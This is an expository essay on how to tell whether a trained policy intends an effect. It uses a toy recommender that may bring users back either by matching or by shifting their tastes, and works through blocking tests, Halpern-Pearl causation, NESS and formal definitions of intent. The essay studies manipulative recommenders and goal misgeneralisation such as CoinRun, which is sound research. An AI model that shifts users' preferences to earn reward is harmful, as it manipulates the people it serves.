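# Attributing intent to a trained policy when several causal routes lead to its reward

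## What it means to say that a trained policy intends an effect

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers rarely write this rule by hand. Instead, they choose a numerical reward, let a neural network act, and adjust the network so that it takes high-reward actions more often. People who study the resulting policy often want to know what it intends. For example, a content recommender might show a programme in order to change its viewers' tastes, or the change might be only a side effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that ideas such as deception, manipulation and blame depend on this distinction. Intent becomes hard to determine when a single action earns its reward in more than one way.

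### A recommender with two routes to its reward

Suppose a recommender chooses between a series (action *a*) and a neutral item (action *n*). The series suits the user's existing tastes (call this effect Match) and also changes those tastes (Shift). The neutral item does neither. The user returns if either effect occurs. The recommender receives a reward of 1 if the user returns, minus 0.1 for recommending the series. So *a* earns 0.9 and *n* earns 0, and any competent training process will produce a policy that picks *a*.

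A route is a chain of effects from the action to the reward. Two routes are redundant when each would secure the reward without the other, as Match and Shift would here.

Users are less predictable than that, so in a noisy version the series produces Match with probability 0.9 and, independently, Shift with probability 0.8. The user stays away only if both fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The user therefore returns with probability 0.98, and *a* earns 0.88.

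Researchers worry about real systems that roughly resemble this toy example. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a recommender built to maximise engagement might do best by nudging users into a long video series, because the time they have already put in keeps them watching. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user either addictive content or whichever of comedy or drama the user prefers, and both strategies earn full watch-time. Each route in that system has its own action, so an observer can tell the routes apart by looking at the screen. In the running example, the series has both effects, so the screen looks the same whichever effect the policy intends.

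### The blocking test and why it fails

If we suspect that the recommender shows the series in order to change tastes, the obvious check is to prevent the series from changing tastes and see whether the recommender still shows it. We call this the blocking test.

The test works well in ordinary cases. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were parked on another street, but he would have no reason to if the insurance were cancelled. By this test, the money is his reason and the damage to the car is a by-product, which is what almost anyone would say.

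Applying the test to the recommender requires a more exact idea of "prevent". A structural causal model supplies one. It consists of variables and equations, and *A Theory of Structural Determination* sets out the standard form: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; and one equation for each endogenous variable. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the 1920s and the biologist Sewall Wright.) For the recommender the equations are short:

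- Match = 1 if the action is *a* and the user happens to like the series already; otherwise 0.
- Shift = 1 if the action is *a* and the user happens to be susceptible; otherwise 0.
- Return = 1 if Match = 1 or Shift = 1; otherwise 0.
- Reward = Return − 0.1 if the action is *a*; Reward = Return if the action is *n*.

The two "happens to" clauses are the exogenous variables. They always hold in the plain version and hold with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 in the noisy version. The action has no equation yet. Ward and colleagues use an extension called the structural causal influence model, which marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. In that model, the policy is the missing equation for the decision.

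An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. We block Shift by replacing its equation with "Shift = 0, whatever the action". Recomputing the reward under each possible block gives the following results.

| Effect blocked | Reward for *a*, plain | Reward for *a*, noisy | Reward for *n* | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0 | *a* |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 | *a* |
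| Match | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 | *a* |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | *n* |

In the plain version, the series still earns 0.9 if we block either Shift or Match alone, because the other effect still brings the user back. Taken literally, the test implies that the recommender acts for the sake of neither effect. Yet if we block both, recommending the series loses 0.1 and gains nothing, so a reward-maximising recommender drops it. Together, the two effects are the whole reason for recommending the series. The test still fails when noise is added. Blocking Shift alone then lowers the reward by 0.08 and blocking Match alone lowers it by 0.18, but neither changes the choice.

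Lawyers have long known of this structure. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) describes a firing squad in which two bullets, each fatal on its own, hit a man at the same moment. If a shot counts as a cause only when the man would have survived without it, then neither shot caused his death, because the other would have killed him anyway.

The test's result also changes with the penalty for recommending the series in the noisy version. At a penalty of 0.1, blocking either route leaves the choice unchanged. At 0.85, the series earns 0.13 with both routes open, 0.05 with Shift blocked, and −0.05 with Match blocked, so Match now appears to be a reason and Shift does not. At 0.95, the series earns 0.03, and blocking either effect pushes it below zero, so both appear to be reasons. Yet the series affects the user in exactly the same way at all three penalties. The test detects whether blocking an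 effect would change the choice at a given penalty, but an effect can be part of why an agent acts even if blocking it would not change the choice.

The case at 0.95 resembles another of Ward and colleagues' examples, in which a donor gives to charity to help people, to look good to friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if only one of these benefits were available. When an action has several reasons, blocking tends to reveal them if each is too weak alone to produce the action, and to miss them if each is strong enough alone.

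Persistence under a block is also consistent with several kinds of policy. A recommender would keep recommending the series after someone blocked Shift if it picked the series purely for Match, if it sought a return by either route, if it had simply come to recommend the series every time, or if it couldn't detect the block. For reasons like these, formal definitions of intent use an intervention that guarantees the effect instead of one that blocks it.

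### Ends, means and side effects

An end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a means is something it brings about because that leads to the end. A side effect is a result that is neither, even if the agent foresaw it. In the usual illustration, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians as a means of breaking the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die as a side effect.

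In the running example, the reward is the natural candidate for the end, and Match and Shift are candidates for means. Disputes about a particular recommender are usually over whether Shift is a means or only a side effect of Match.

Criminal law has terms for both. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) collects the legal definitions with software in mind. Direct intent covers whatever the agent aims at, including the means. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his final purpose was public-spirited. A directly intended result need not be pleasant or likely. An assassin who tries a very long shot and happens to hit has still intended to hit. Likewise, the noisy recommender's policy could aim at Shift even if it rarely brought Shift about.

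Oblique intent covers near-certain side effects of what the agent aims at. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, not wanting to kill the passengers but knowing that they will die if it explodes. From here on, "intends" alone means direct intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) explains the drawback of this choice, which is that a narrow notion of intent lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects. Finding that a recommender does not directly intend to change anyone's tastes would not settle whether its operator should tolerate the change.

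Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* distinguishes direct from oblique intention, then subdivides direct intention in a way that fits redundant routes well. Its example is Sir Walter Tyrrel, who shot King William II of England while hunting. Tyrrel might have meant to hit the king in both the leg and the hand, or in one or the other but not both. Or he might have been content with "either the one or the other, or both, as it may happen", which Bentham calls indiscriminate intention. An agent that understands the situation and cares only about the user's return intends Match and Shift in this indiscriminate way. Much of the confusion about such systems comes from insisting that the agent either doesn't intend Shift or is set on Shift in particular, when both descriptions are wrong.

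Two old difficulties with side effects also arise here. The first, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is that some harms are so closely tied to the means that nobody has found a principled way to say whether they are part of it. A series that changes people's tastes by getting them to enjoy it raises the same problem, which is why Match has to refer to the tastes the user had before the recommendation. The second difficulty is that observers' disapproval affects their judgments of intent. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the encyclopedia's article also covers, people more readily called a result intentional when they disapproved of it. Most people would rather a recommender matched tastes than altered them, so they are likely to suspect intent behind Shift sooner than behind Match, even when the evidence is the same.

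### Having a reason and acting for it

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason to do something from doing it for that reason. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Both reasons favour the trip, so something else must distinguish the one she acted on.

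According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Davidson took a reason to be a pair of mental states, roughly a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and held that an agent acts for the reason that causes the action. Carl Ginet replies that an accompanying intention can pick out the reason without causing anything, and George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal instead to purposes that do not reduce to causes. Capraru concedes that these replies meet Davidson's original challenge, but argues that they do not explain why people's actions so regularly fit their reasons.

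Whatever its merits for people, the causal view has a practical advantage for trained networks because an experimenter can intervene on causes. Appealing to an accompanying intention does not help, since the dispute is about whether the network has one.

The blocking test is still unreliable on the causal view. Capraru suggests that if someone removed Amelie's reason to see Carol, then, other things being equal, she would stay at home. That holds only if she would not go to see Steve instead. If she would, removing Carol does not prevent the trip, even though Carol is why she went. Davidson's distinction still makes sense in this case, but the simplest experiment for detecting it gives the wrong result.

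People can also act for several reasons at once. The encyclopedia's example is someone who vacuums early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. So a recommender with two routes to its reward might be acting for Match alone, for Shift alone, or for both, and we cannot tell which just from the fact that both routes lead to reward.

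### Three questions that are often run together

When someone asserts that a recommender "is trying to change people's tastes", the claim may concern any of three things.

*What did the effect contribute to the reward?* This question is about the user and the world. Did the user come back because of Shift, Match, or both? One could answer it without knowing anything about how the recommender works internally, or even whether it learned anything.

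*What did training reward?* This question concerns the process that produced the policy. Carroll and colleagues informally say that a behaviour has an incentive if it increases the reward the system receives in training. Training in the running example rewards returns, giving 0.9 whichever effect brought the user back. Both routes therefore had an incentive in this sense, although redundancy complicates matters on the formal account, which uses the term "instrumental control incentive".

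Whether a trained policy intends an effect is properly a question about what the trained network responds to. A trained policy intends Shift if it picks the series at least partly because the series changes tastes.

A system's incentives can differ from what it intends. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system might never act on an incentive it had: too little data, too little training, too small a network, or a training process that settled on an inferior solution. They also describe a system that does something manipulative while trying out actions more or less at random. That behaviour may earn reward and may harm someone, but it looks accidental.

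Ward and colleagues discuss a cleaner case from the video game CoinRun. Designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run there. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and kept running to the far right. The policy responded to the end of the level, even though training had rewarded collecting the coin.

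The same thing could happen with the series. One network might learn to recommend whatever fits a user's history, a second might learn to recommend whatever will move the user's tastes furthest, and a third might just learn to put the series at the top. If the series always both fit the user's history and moved their tastes furthest during training, all three networks would have recommended it every time and earned a reward of 0.9. Nobody could tell them apart from the actions and rewards recorded in that training.

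Records of user behaviour may be no better. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. A recommender that receives only click data has the same information about both. The paper's model therefore includes the user's interests as a separate hidden variable, with an arrow to it from earlier recommendations. That arrow is the Shift route, and the variable it leads to is not directly observable to the recommender or an outside observer.

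One can reasonably doubt whether a network can act "because" of a consequence at all. Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions are rewarded without learning to predict what they will lead to, may involve no explicit forecast of outcomes. Carroll and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard, requiring that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that nobody agrees on how to establish this. A more modest standard, already in use, relies on behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition of intent as a description of what an agent would do in altered circumstances, without making any claim about its mental life.

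By that standard, evidence about intent has to come from circumstances not yet observed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes collecting it by generating scenarios similar to a recorded run, checking each for signs of intentional behaviour, and adding more until the evidence supports a conclusion or the search reaches a preset limit. For the recommender, though, a scenario that differs only slightly from the original will usually still include both effects. Telling the three networks apart requires scenarios in which the series suits a user without changing them, or changes a user it does not suit, and someone probably has to construct those deliberately.

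## Mapping the routes and finding which of them caused the reward

To construct a scenario that contains one effect and not the other, an experimenter needs a map of how the series leads to the reward. The recommender's equations provide one. Arrows run from the action to Match and to Shift, from each of those to Return, and from Return to the reward. Another arrow runs directly from the action to the reward, for the 0.1 penalty. With this map we can ask which effect brought a particular user back. That is a question about *actual causation*, meaning what caused an outcome in a particular case rather than what tends to cause it. Actual causation has proved surprisingly hard to define, and the answer in a given case depends partly on how one draws the map.

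### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that the modeller chooses the variables and that there need be no objectively right set. Once the variables are chosen, the equations relating them are a matter of fact that an experiment could in principle check. In their example, a traffic engineer blames a car crash on the road design, a sociologist blames a nearby pub, and a psychologist blames the driver's recent break-up, and all three can be right.

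If the model had a single variable, Engagement, in place of Match and Shift, Engagement would be the obvious cause of the return, and nobody could state the dispute over Shift. So the model needs a separate variable for every effect whose role is in doubt. Each of these variables also has to be endogenous because, as *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) points out, the standard definitions allow interventions only on endogenous variables. If the modeller treated Match as part of the user's background circumstances, the analysis could never switch it off, and Shift would appear to make no difference to the return for any user who already liked the series.

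A graph can describe how users respond or how the agent believes they respond. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over causal models, together with a utility function. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) adds learning. The agent intervenes, observes some of what follows, and revises its beliefs about which equations hold. The graph of the agent's beliefs can easily differ from the graph of the world. For example, a recommender might select programmes purely for their fit with a user's history, and nothing in its network might correspond to Shift, even though Shift does bring users back.

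*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that an observer can reconstruct an agent's causal model from its preferences over interventions, provided those preferences satisfy certain axioms. In the plain version of the example, an agent that understood its users would give up nothing to stop someone blocking Shift alone, but up to 0.9 to stop someone blocking both effects. A deployed recommender chooses only programmes, never interventions on its users, so an observer would have to learn those preferences some other way. In any case, the right graph for finding out what brought the user back is the graph of the world, rather than the agent's model of it.

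### How two effects can combine

Match and Shift need not be redundant. The table gives the reward for recommending the series under five rules. Every rule yields 0.9 when both effects occur, and the neutral item always earns 0.

| Structure | Rule | Shift blocked | Match blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | Return if Match or Shift | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Effects add up | 0.5 for each effect, less 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
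| Return takes both | Return if Match and Shift | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Shift is a backup | Shift acts only if Match fails | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Shift is inert | Return if Match | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

As long as both effects keep occurring, the reward log is the same under all five rules. Blocking effects distinguishes some of the rules. When the effects add up, a reward-maximising recommender keeps choosing the series if either one is blocked, just as it does when either effect suffices, but the reward drops to 0.4. Someone who watched only the choice of item would miss that drop. An inert Shift looks the same as a redundant one until somebody blocks Match as well. The backup rule and the "either suffices" rule have identical rows, so telling them apart requires looking at what happens between the effects and the return.

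The same effects can also fall under different rules for different users. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies' waste was needed. If it takes 50, either company's waste would have been enough alone. If it takes 80, only the larger company's waste would have been enough alone. Users presumably have thresholds too, so a bored user might come back for either reason, while a busy one might need both.

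### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Lawyers call the test that failed on the firing squad the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in *Causes and Explanations*, which first appeared in 2001, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 paper simplifies it again. Under this *modified definition*, a candidate (one event, or several taken together) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

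1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the candidate, the outcome does not happen.
3. The candidate is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

When no variables are held fixed, condition 2 is the but-for test. Condition 3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

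In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test. A model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, so Halpern adds a variable for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) describes another model of the story, which uses time-indexed variables and gives the same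 result.

Suppose two arsonists drop matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match would burn the whole forest down, and neither fire does so before the other. If we remove one match, the forest still burns, and holding the other match at its actual value (dropped) guarantees that it does. If we remove both, there is no fire. Under the modified definition, the two matches together are a cause, and each is only *part* of a cause.

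The recommender in the plain version works the same way. Blocking either Shift or Match leaves the return in place, even when the other is held fixed, so neither is a cause by itself. The pair {Shift, Match} is the cause of the return.

The 2001 and 2005 definitions give a different answer because they let the analyst set other variables to values they did not actually have. If the analyst sets Match to 0, the return depends entirely on Shift, so Shift is a cause in its own right. Match is a cause for the same reason. To avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause too, the definitions require that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome still occurs when the analyst restores other variables to their actual values.

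The 2001 version of the check was too weak. Halpern describes a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading caused the death, because the analyst could imagine that B had shot and C had not. The 2005 definition also requires the death to follow when the analyst keeps only some of those imagined changes. If the analyst still imagines that C did not shoot but no longer imagines that B did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

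The versions disagree about the recommender less than it seems, since Halpern suggests treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause" when using the modified definition. But taken strictly, the modified definition preserves a distinction that the older ones lose. If the return requires both effects, Match and Shift are two separate causes, and if either effect is enough, they are two parts of a single cause. The 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* makes this distinction in its theory of explanation instead, where one lit match is a reasonable explanation of the fire only if one would have been enough to start it.

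The recommender differs from the arsonists in that a single act produces both effects. Recommending the series is a but-for cause of the return, because the neutral item would have produced neither effect. Halpern uses a model with this structure against an earlier definition by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Hitchcock's definition requires a path along which the outcome depends on the cause while everything off the path keeps its actual value. No such path exists here, because holding either Match or Shift at 1 removes the action's effect through the other. The action caused the return, but not along either path alone. Anyone measuring path-specific effects, the parts of an action's influence that travel along chosen routes, faces the same problem.

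### Backups, and how added variables change the verdict

Suppose a user who likes the series comes back the next morning to continue it. A user whose tastes have changed comes back in the evening to look for something similar, unless they already came back that morning. Shift is now a backup for Match, and two more variables record which route operated:

- Morning = 1 if Match = 1; otherwise 0.
- Evening = 1 if Shift = 1 and Morning = 0; otherwise 0.
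- Return = 1 if Morning = 1 or Evening = 1; otherwise 0.

When both effects occur, the user comes back in the morning, so Evening is 0. If we hold Evening at 0 and remove Match, the user stays away, so Match is a cause of the return. Shift is not a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw is not. If the modeller leaves out Morning and Evening, the model has the same structure as the arsonists example, and Match and Shift are again a joint cause.

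That seems like a good reason to add detail, but added detail can also change which routes count as causes, even when the user returns under exactly the same conditions. This should worry anyone auditing a recommender. Halpern shows the problem with a forest fire example that carries over directly. One model adds three variables, "Match acted alone", "Shift acted alone" and "both acted", and makes the return depend on them. Holding the first two at 0, their actual value, and removing Shift now prevents the return, so Shift becomes a full cause by itself. The same is true of Match. Another model adds only "Match acted alone" and makes the return depend on that variable and on Shift. In that model, Shift is a cause and Match is not even part of one.

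Halpern considers this a feature, because including a variable for a mechanism suggests that one cares about the mechanism. But it is less reassuring when two parties disagree about Shift and each can pick the variables that favour its case. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that a modeller has to justify the choice, as would a lawyer arguing that faulty brakes caused an accident. One sensible requirement is that a variable stand for something an experimenter could observe and change separately. Morning and Evening meet this requirement, since visits have timestamps and an operator could close the service in the evenings. "Match acted alone" does not, at least if it is only a label for a combination of Match and Shift, because nobody could hold it at 0 while Match occurs and Shift does not.

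### The sufficient-set account

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test instead counts a condition as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. The set must consist of conditions that actually held, be enough for the outcome, and stop being enough once the candidate cause is removed. Shift alone is enough for the user's return, and removing it leaves the empty set, which is not enough, so Shift is a cause. Match is a cause for the same reason, and each counts even though the other was also enough.

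Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, writes this test in structural equations and includes Wright's assumption that causes chain together, so that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This assumption gives an absurd result in the backup variant when a user dislikes the series but it changes their tastes. The series' failure to suit the user caused the lack of a morning visit, which in turn caused the evening visit. By chaining, the failure to suit the user caused the user to come back.

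Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition solves this by comparing paths. It counts a candidate as a cause only if some alternative to it would not lead to the outcome along the same path or any part of that path. If the series had suited the user, the user would have come back by way of Morning, which is already on the path in question. The failure to match therefore no longer counts as a cause.

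He compares paths as well as outcomes to handle cases like that of a trainee assassin who shoots the victim while a supervisor waits to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens did not count the trainee's shot as a cause, since the victim would have died either way. The newer definition does, because the supervisor's shot is not on the trainee's path.

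The two traditions are closer than their history suggests. In a 2021 paper, Beckers builds twelve definitions out of different notions of sufficiency and necessity, and proves that Halpern's modified definition is equivalent to one of them. But he also gives examples against Halpern's definition, and some of these are relevant to recommender systems.

In a case from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang obeys its leader's order to join him in shooting someone, and any one of the shots would have killed. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the leader's act is the only cause. The recommender has this structure if the series changes people's tastes *by* suiting them, so that Match produces Shift and either would bring the user back. Without Match there would be no Shift either, and the user would not come back, so Match is a but-for cause. The pair {Shift, Match} is therefore no longer minimal,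 and Shift is neither a cause nor part of one. Shift is a cause under all of Beckers's definitions and the older Halpern-Pearl ones.

The other example, in Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), changes the prisoner's case so that C shoots only if B does not. A's loading of the unused gun then becomes part of a cause under the modified definition. For a comparable recommender, suppose changed tastes bring a user back only if the platform offers similar programmes. Whenever it does not offer them, it sends a reminder email, which always works. The series changes the user's tastes, the platform offers nothing similar, and the email brings the user back. Shift is part of a cause of that return under the modified definition, although the changed tastes did nothing, but it is not a cause under the Counterfactual NESS definition.

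Nobody has settled which definition is right. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) still describes considerable disagreement, and Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. The choice hardly matters for a recommender whose two effects arise separately, because every definition gives both effects some part in the user's return. It matters a lot if Match produces Shift, because the modified definition would then give no weight to a change in tastes that was enough on its own to bring the user back. A sufficient-set definition seems the better tool in that case.

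### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how responsible a cause is instead of only asking whether it is a cause. A candidate's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on the candidate. If the candidate is not a cause, its degree is 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one winning vote became decisive, so each winning voter has degree 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has degree 1. In the plain version of the recommender, one change (removing Match) makes the return depend on Shift, so Shift has degree 1/2, and so does Match.

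The next table gives the results for the other structures when both effects occur. Chockler and Halpern build on the 2001 definition of cause, so Shift can have a positive degree in the last row without being a cause under the modified definition.

| Structure | Cause under the modified definition | Match | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | The pair jointly | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effects add up; outcome is "reward equals 0.9" | Each separately | 1 | 1 |
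| Effects add up; outcome is "reward exceeds 0" | The pair jointly | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Return takes both | Each separately | 1 | 1 |
| Shift is a backup | Match | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shift is inert | Match | 1 | 0 |
| Match produces Shift | Match | 1 | 1/2 |

The additive structure has two rows because the answer depends on which outcome is being explained. Each effect was necessary for the full reward, but either was enough to make the series better than the neutral item. The second outcome, being better than the neutral item, is probably the relevant one for explaining a choice between the two items. The backup row follows Chockler and Halpern's figures for Suzy (1/2) and Billy (0), and it excludes the case in which the backup inexplicably fails. If we allow that case, Match has a degree of responsibility of 1.

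These degrees need not add up to 1; the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6. Degrees also depend on how finely the modeller divides the effects. If the modeller split Shift into two separate changes in taste, each enough to bring the user back, there would be three redundant routes with degree 1/3 each, and Match's degree would fall even though nothing had changed for the user.

In the noisy version, the routes that caused the reward vary from user to user. Both effects occur for 72% of users, Match alone for 18%, Shift alone for 8%, and neither for 2%. Shift has degree 1/2 when both occur and degree 1 when it occurs alone, so its average across all users is 0.44. The average for Match is 0.54. Blocking Shift lowered the reward by only 0.08 because the block prevents a return only among the 8% of users for whom Shift was the sole route. The drop therefore leaves out the 72% for whom Shift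 was one of two routes.

### Applying the definitions to learned agents

All of these examples are small enough to work through by hand. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) automates the search, using a probabilistic definition of actual cause. Its algorithms found causes of safety violations in Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, two standard test problems for reinforcement learning, and in a simulated F-16 autopilot. The paper leaves partially observable systems to future work. A recommender whose users' tastes are hidden is one such system.

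Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use causal credit to train agents. They take a recorded run, replace some of the agent's actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy, and keep the original run's random outcomes wherever the situation has not changed. They average the resulting changes in reward with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. In one test, the agent's last action determines the reward on one branch, and a coin flip determines it on the other. Their method correctly gives the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch.

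If we apply the Shapley formula to routes instead of actions, Match and Shift get 1/2 each in the plain example, and 0.54 and 0.44 in the noisy one, the same as their average degrees of responsibility. The two measures differ when the return requires both effects. Each route's Shapley value is still 1/2, because the formula divides a fixed total, but each degree of responsibility is 1. However, the method Li and colleagues published divides credit among actions taken at different times, so it would not divide credit between Match and Shift, since the recommender takes only one action.

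None of these calculations uses any information about how the policy chose the series. Chockler and Halpern leave intentions out of their definitions by design, and the equations for Match, Shift and Return describe users. The three networks that learned to recommend the series in different ways would all get the same result, and so would a coin toss that selected it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can bring about an effect intentionally only if its decision actually caused that effect, but recommending the series causes both Match and Shift, so this condition rules out neither. Even if Shift had no effect on Return, the policy could still have been aiming at Shift. If Shift accompanied Match every time during training, a network could have learned to select for Shift and collected the full reward, although Shift never caused any user to return.

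## Testing intent by guaranteeing the effect

To explain why an agent produced an effect, and not only what the effect did, a definition must include what the agent wants and what else it could have done. The formal definitions of intent do this by supposing that the effect will happen anyway. Suppose the user's tastes will change whatever the recommender shows. The neutral item then brings the user back and earns 1, while the series still earns 0.9, so the recommender no longer has a reason to recommend the series. Changing the user's tastes must therefore have been a reason for recommending it. We call this the guarantee test. It works where the blocking test failed because guaranteeing one route makes the other unnecessary, whereas blocking one route leaves the other to bring the user back.

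The details of the test matter more than this simple case suggests. In some versions, the verdict on Shift can change with how much reward the policy loses by recommending the series, or with which other options it had.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intent for actions. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and could not have expected more utility from any alternative. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so they do not intend the seizure.

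Intent is harder to define for effects. A starting definition is that an agent intends an effect if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that effect. The example of a bomb plot shows why this is not enough. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Suppose first that Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would plant it even if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. By this definition, he intends to kill Rufus and not Sibella, which seems right.

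Now suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. He would plant the bomb even if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, because it would still kill Sibella, and the same is true with the two swapped. The starting idea therefore implies that he intends to kill neither of them, although he wants them both dead and has planted a bomb to kill them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention two ways the bomb could make no difference to Rufus. He might be about to die of a heart attack, which guarantees the effect, or he might be wearing a bomb-proof vest, which blocks it. Their formal definition uses the heart attack. In their example the choice doesn't matter, because planting the bomb is worth 50 more than not planting it either way. But it would matter if Louis got the full 100 as soon as either victim died. He would then have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack,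 but as much reason as before if Rufus were wearing the vest.

It works as follows:

1. Choose a *reference set*, meaning the alternative actions with which to compare the actual one.
2. Take a set of effects that includes the effect in question. In every setting the agent considers possible, fix those effects at the values the actual action would give them.
3. Find the expected utility of the best alternative with the effects fixed in this way. The set is sufficient if this is at least as high as the expected utility of the actual action.
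4. Check that the set is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it, including the empty set, is sufficient.

The agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to some minimal sufficient set.

When each death is worth 50, planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis (ignoring the risk of jail). If only one death is guaranteed, whether Rufus's or Sibella's, staying at home is worth 50. If both are guaranteed, staying at home is worth 100, as much as planting the bomb. The pair is therefore the minimal sufficient set, and Louis intends both deaths. The definition uses supersets because neither death alone accounts for planting the bomb. When only Rufus's death has any value, guaranteeing it is sufficient, so minimality excludes Sibella's. Similarly, in Ward and colleagues' example of a charitable donor, the donor's three reasons form the minimal set, which excludes the charity's newsletter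 that the donor also starts to receive.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* restates the minimality condition so that it covers only the smaller sets that still contain the effect in question. Sibella's death would then count as intended even when it is worth nothing to Louis, because the pair of deaths is sufficient and the only smaller set containing her death, her death alone, is not. Any side effect could count as intended in this way if it were paired with a genuine reason. The original wording avoids the problem because it also requires checking the set that contains only Rufus's death, which is sufficient by itself.

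The same paper describes a bomber with two insurance policies who would like either to pay out, and preferably both. If each payout is tested separately, neither counts as intended. Besides using supersets, the paper suggests grouping events that have the same causes and whose utilities have the same sign. Grouping would suit the recommender poorly because it would merge Match and Shift into one variable, making it impossible to test Shift separately.

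So far the definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it wants them to take. A surgeon who operates on a lung cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add two conditions for intending to *bring about* a particular value. The agent must consider the value possible given the action, and no other possible value may have a higher expected utility. They concede that this fits less well when the outcome depends on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but it would be odd to say they intend to, and they would also be happy with a smaller prize.

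### Ward and colleagues' definition

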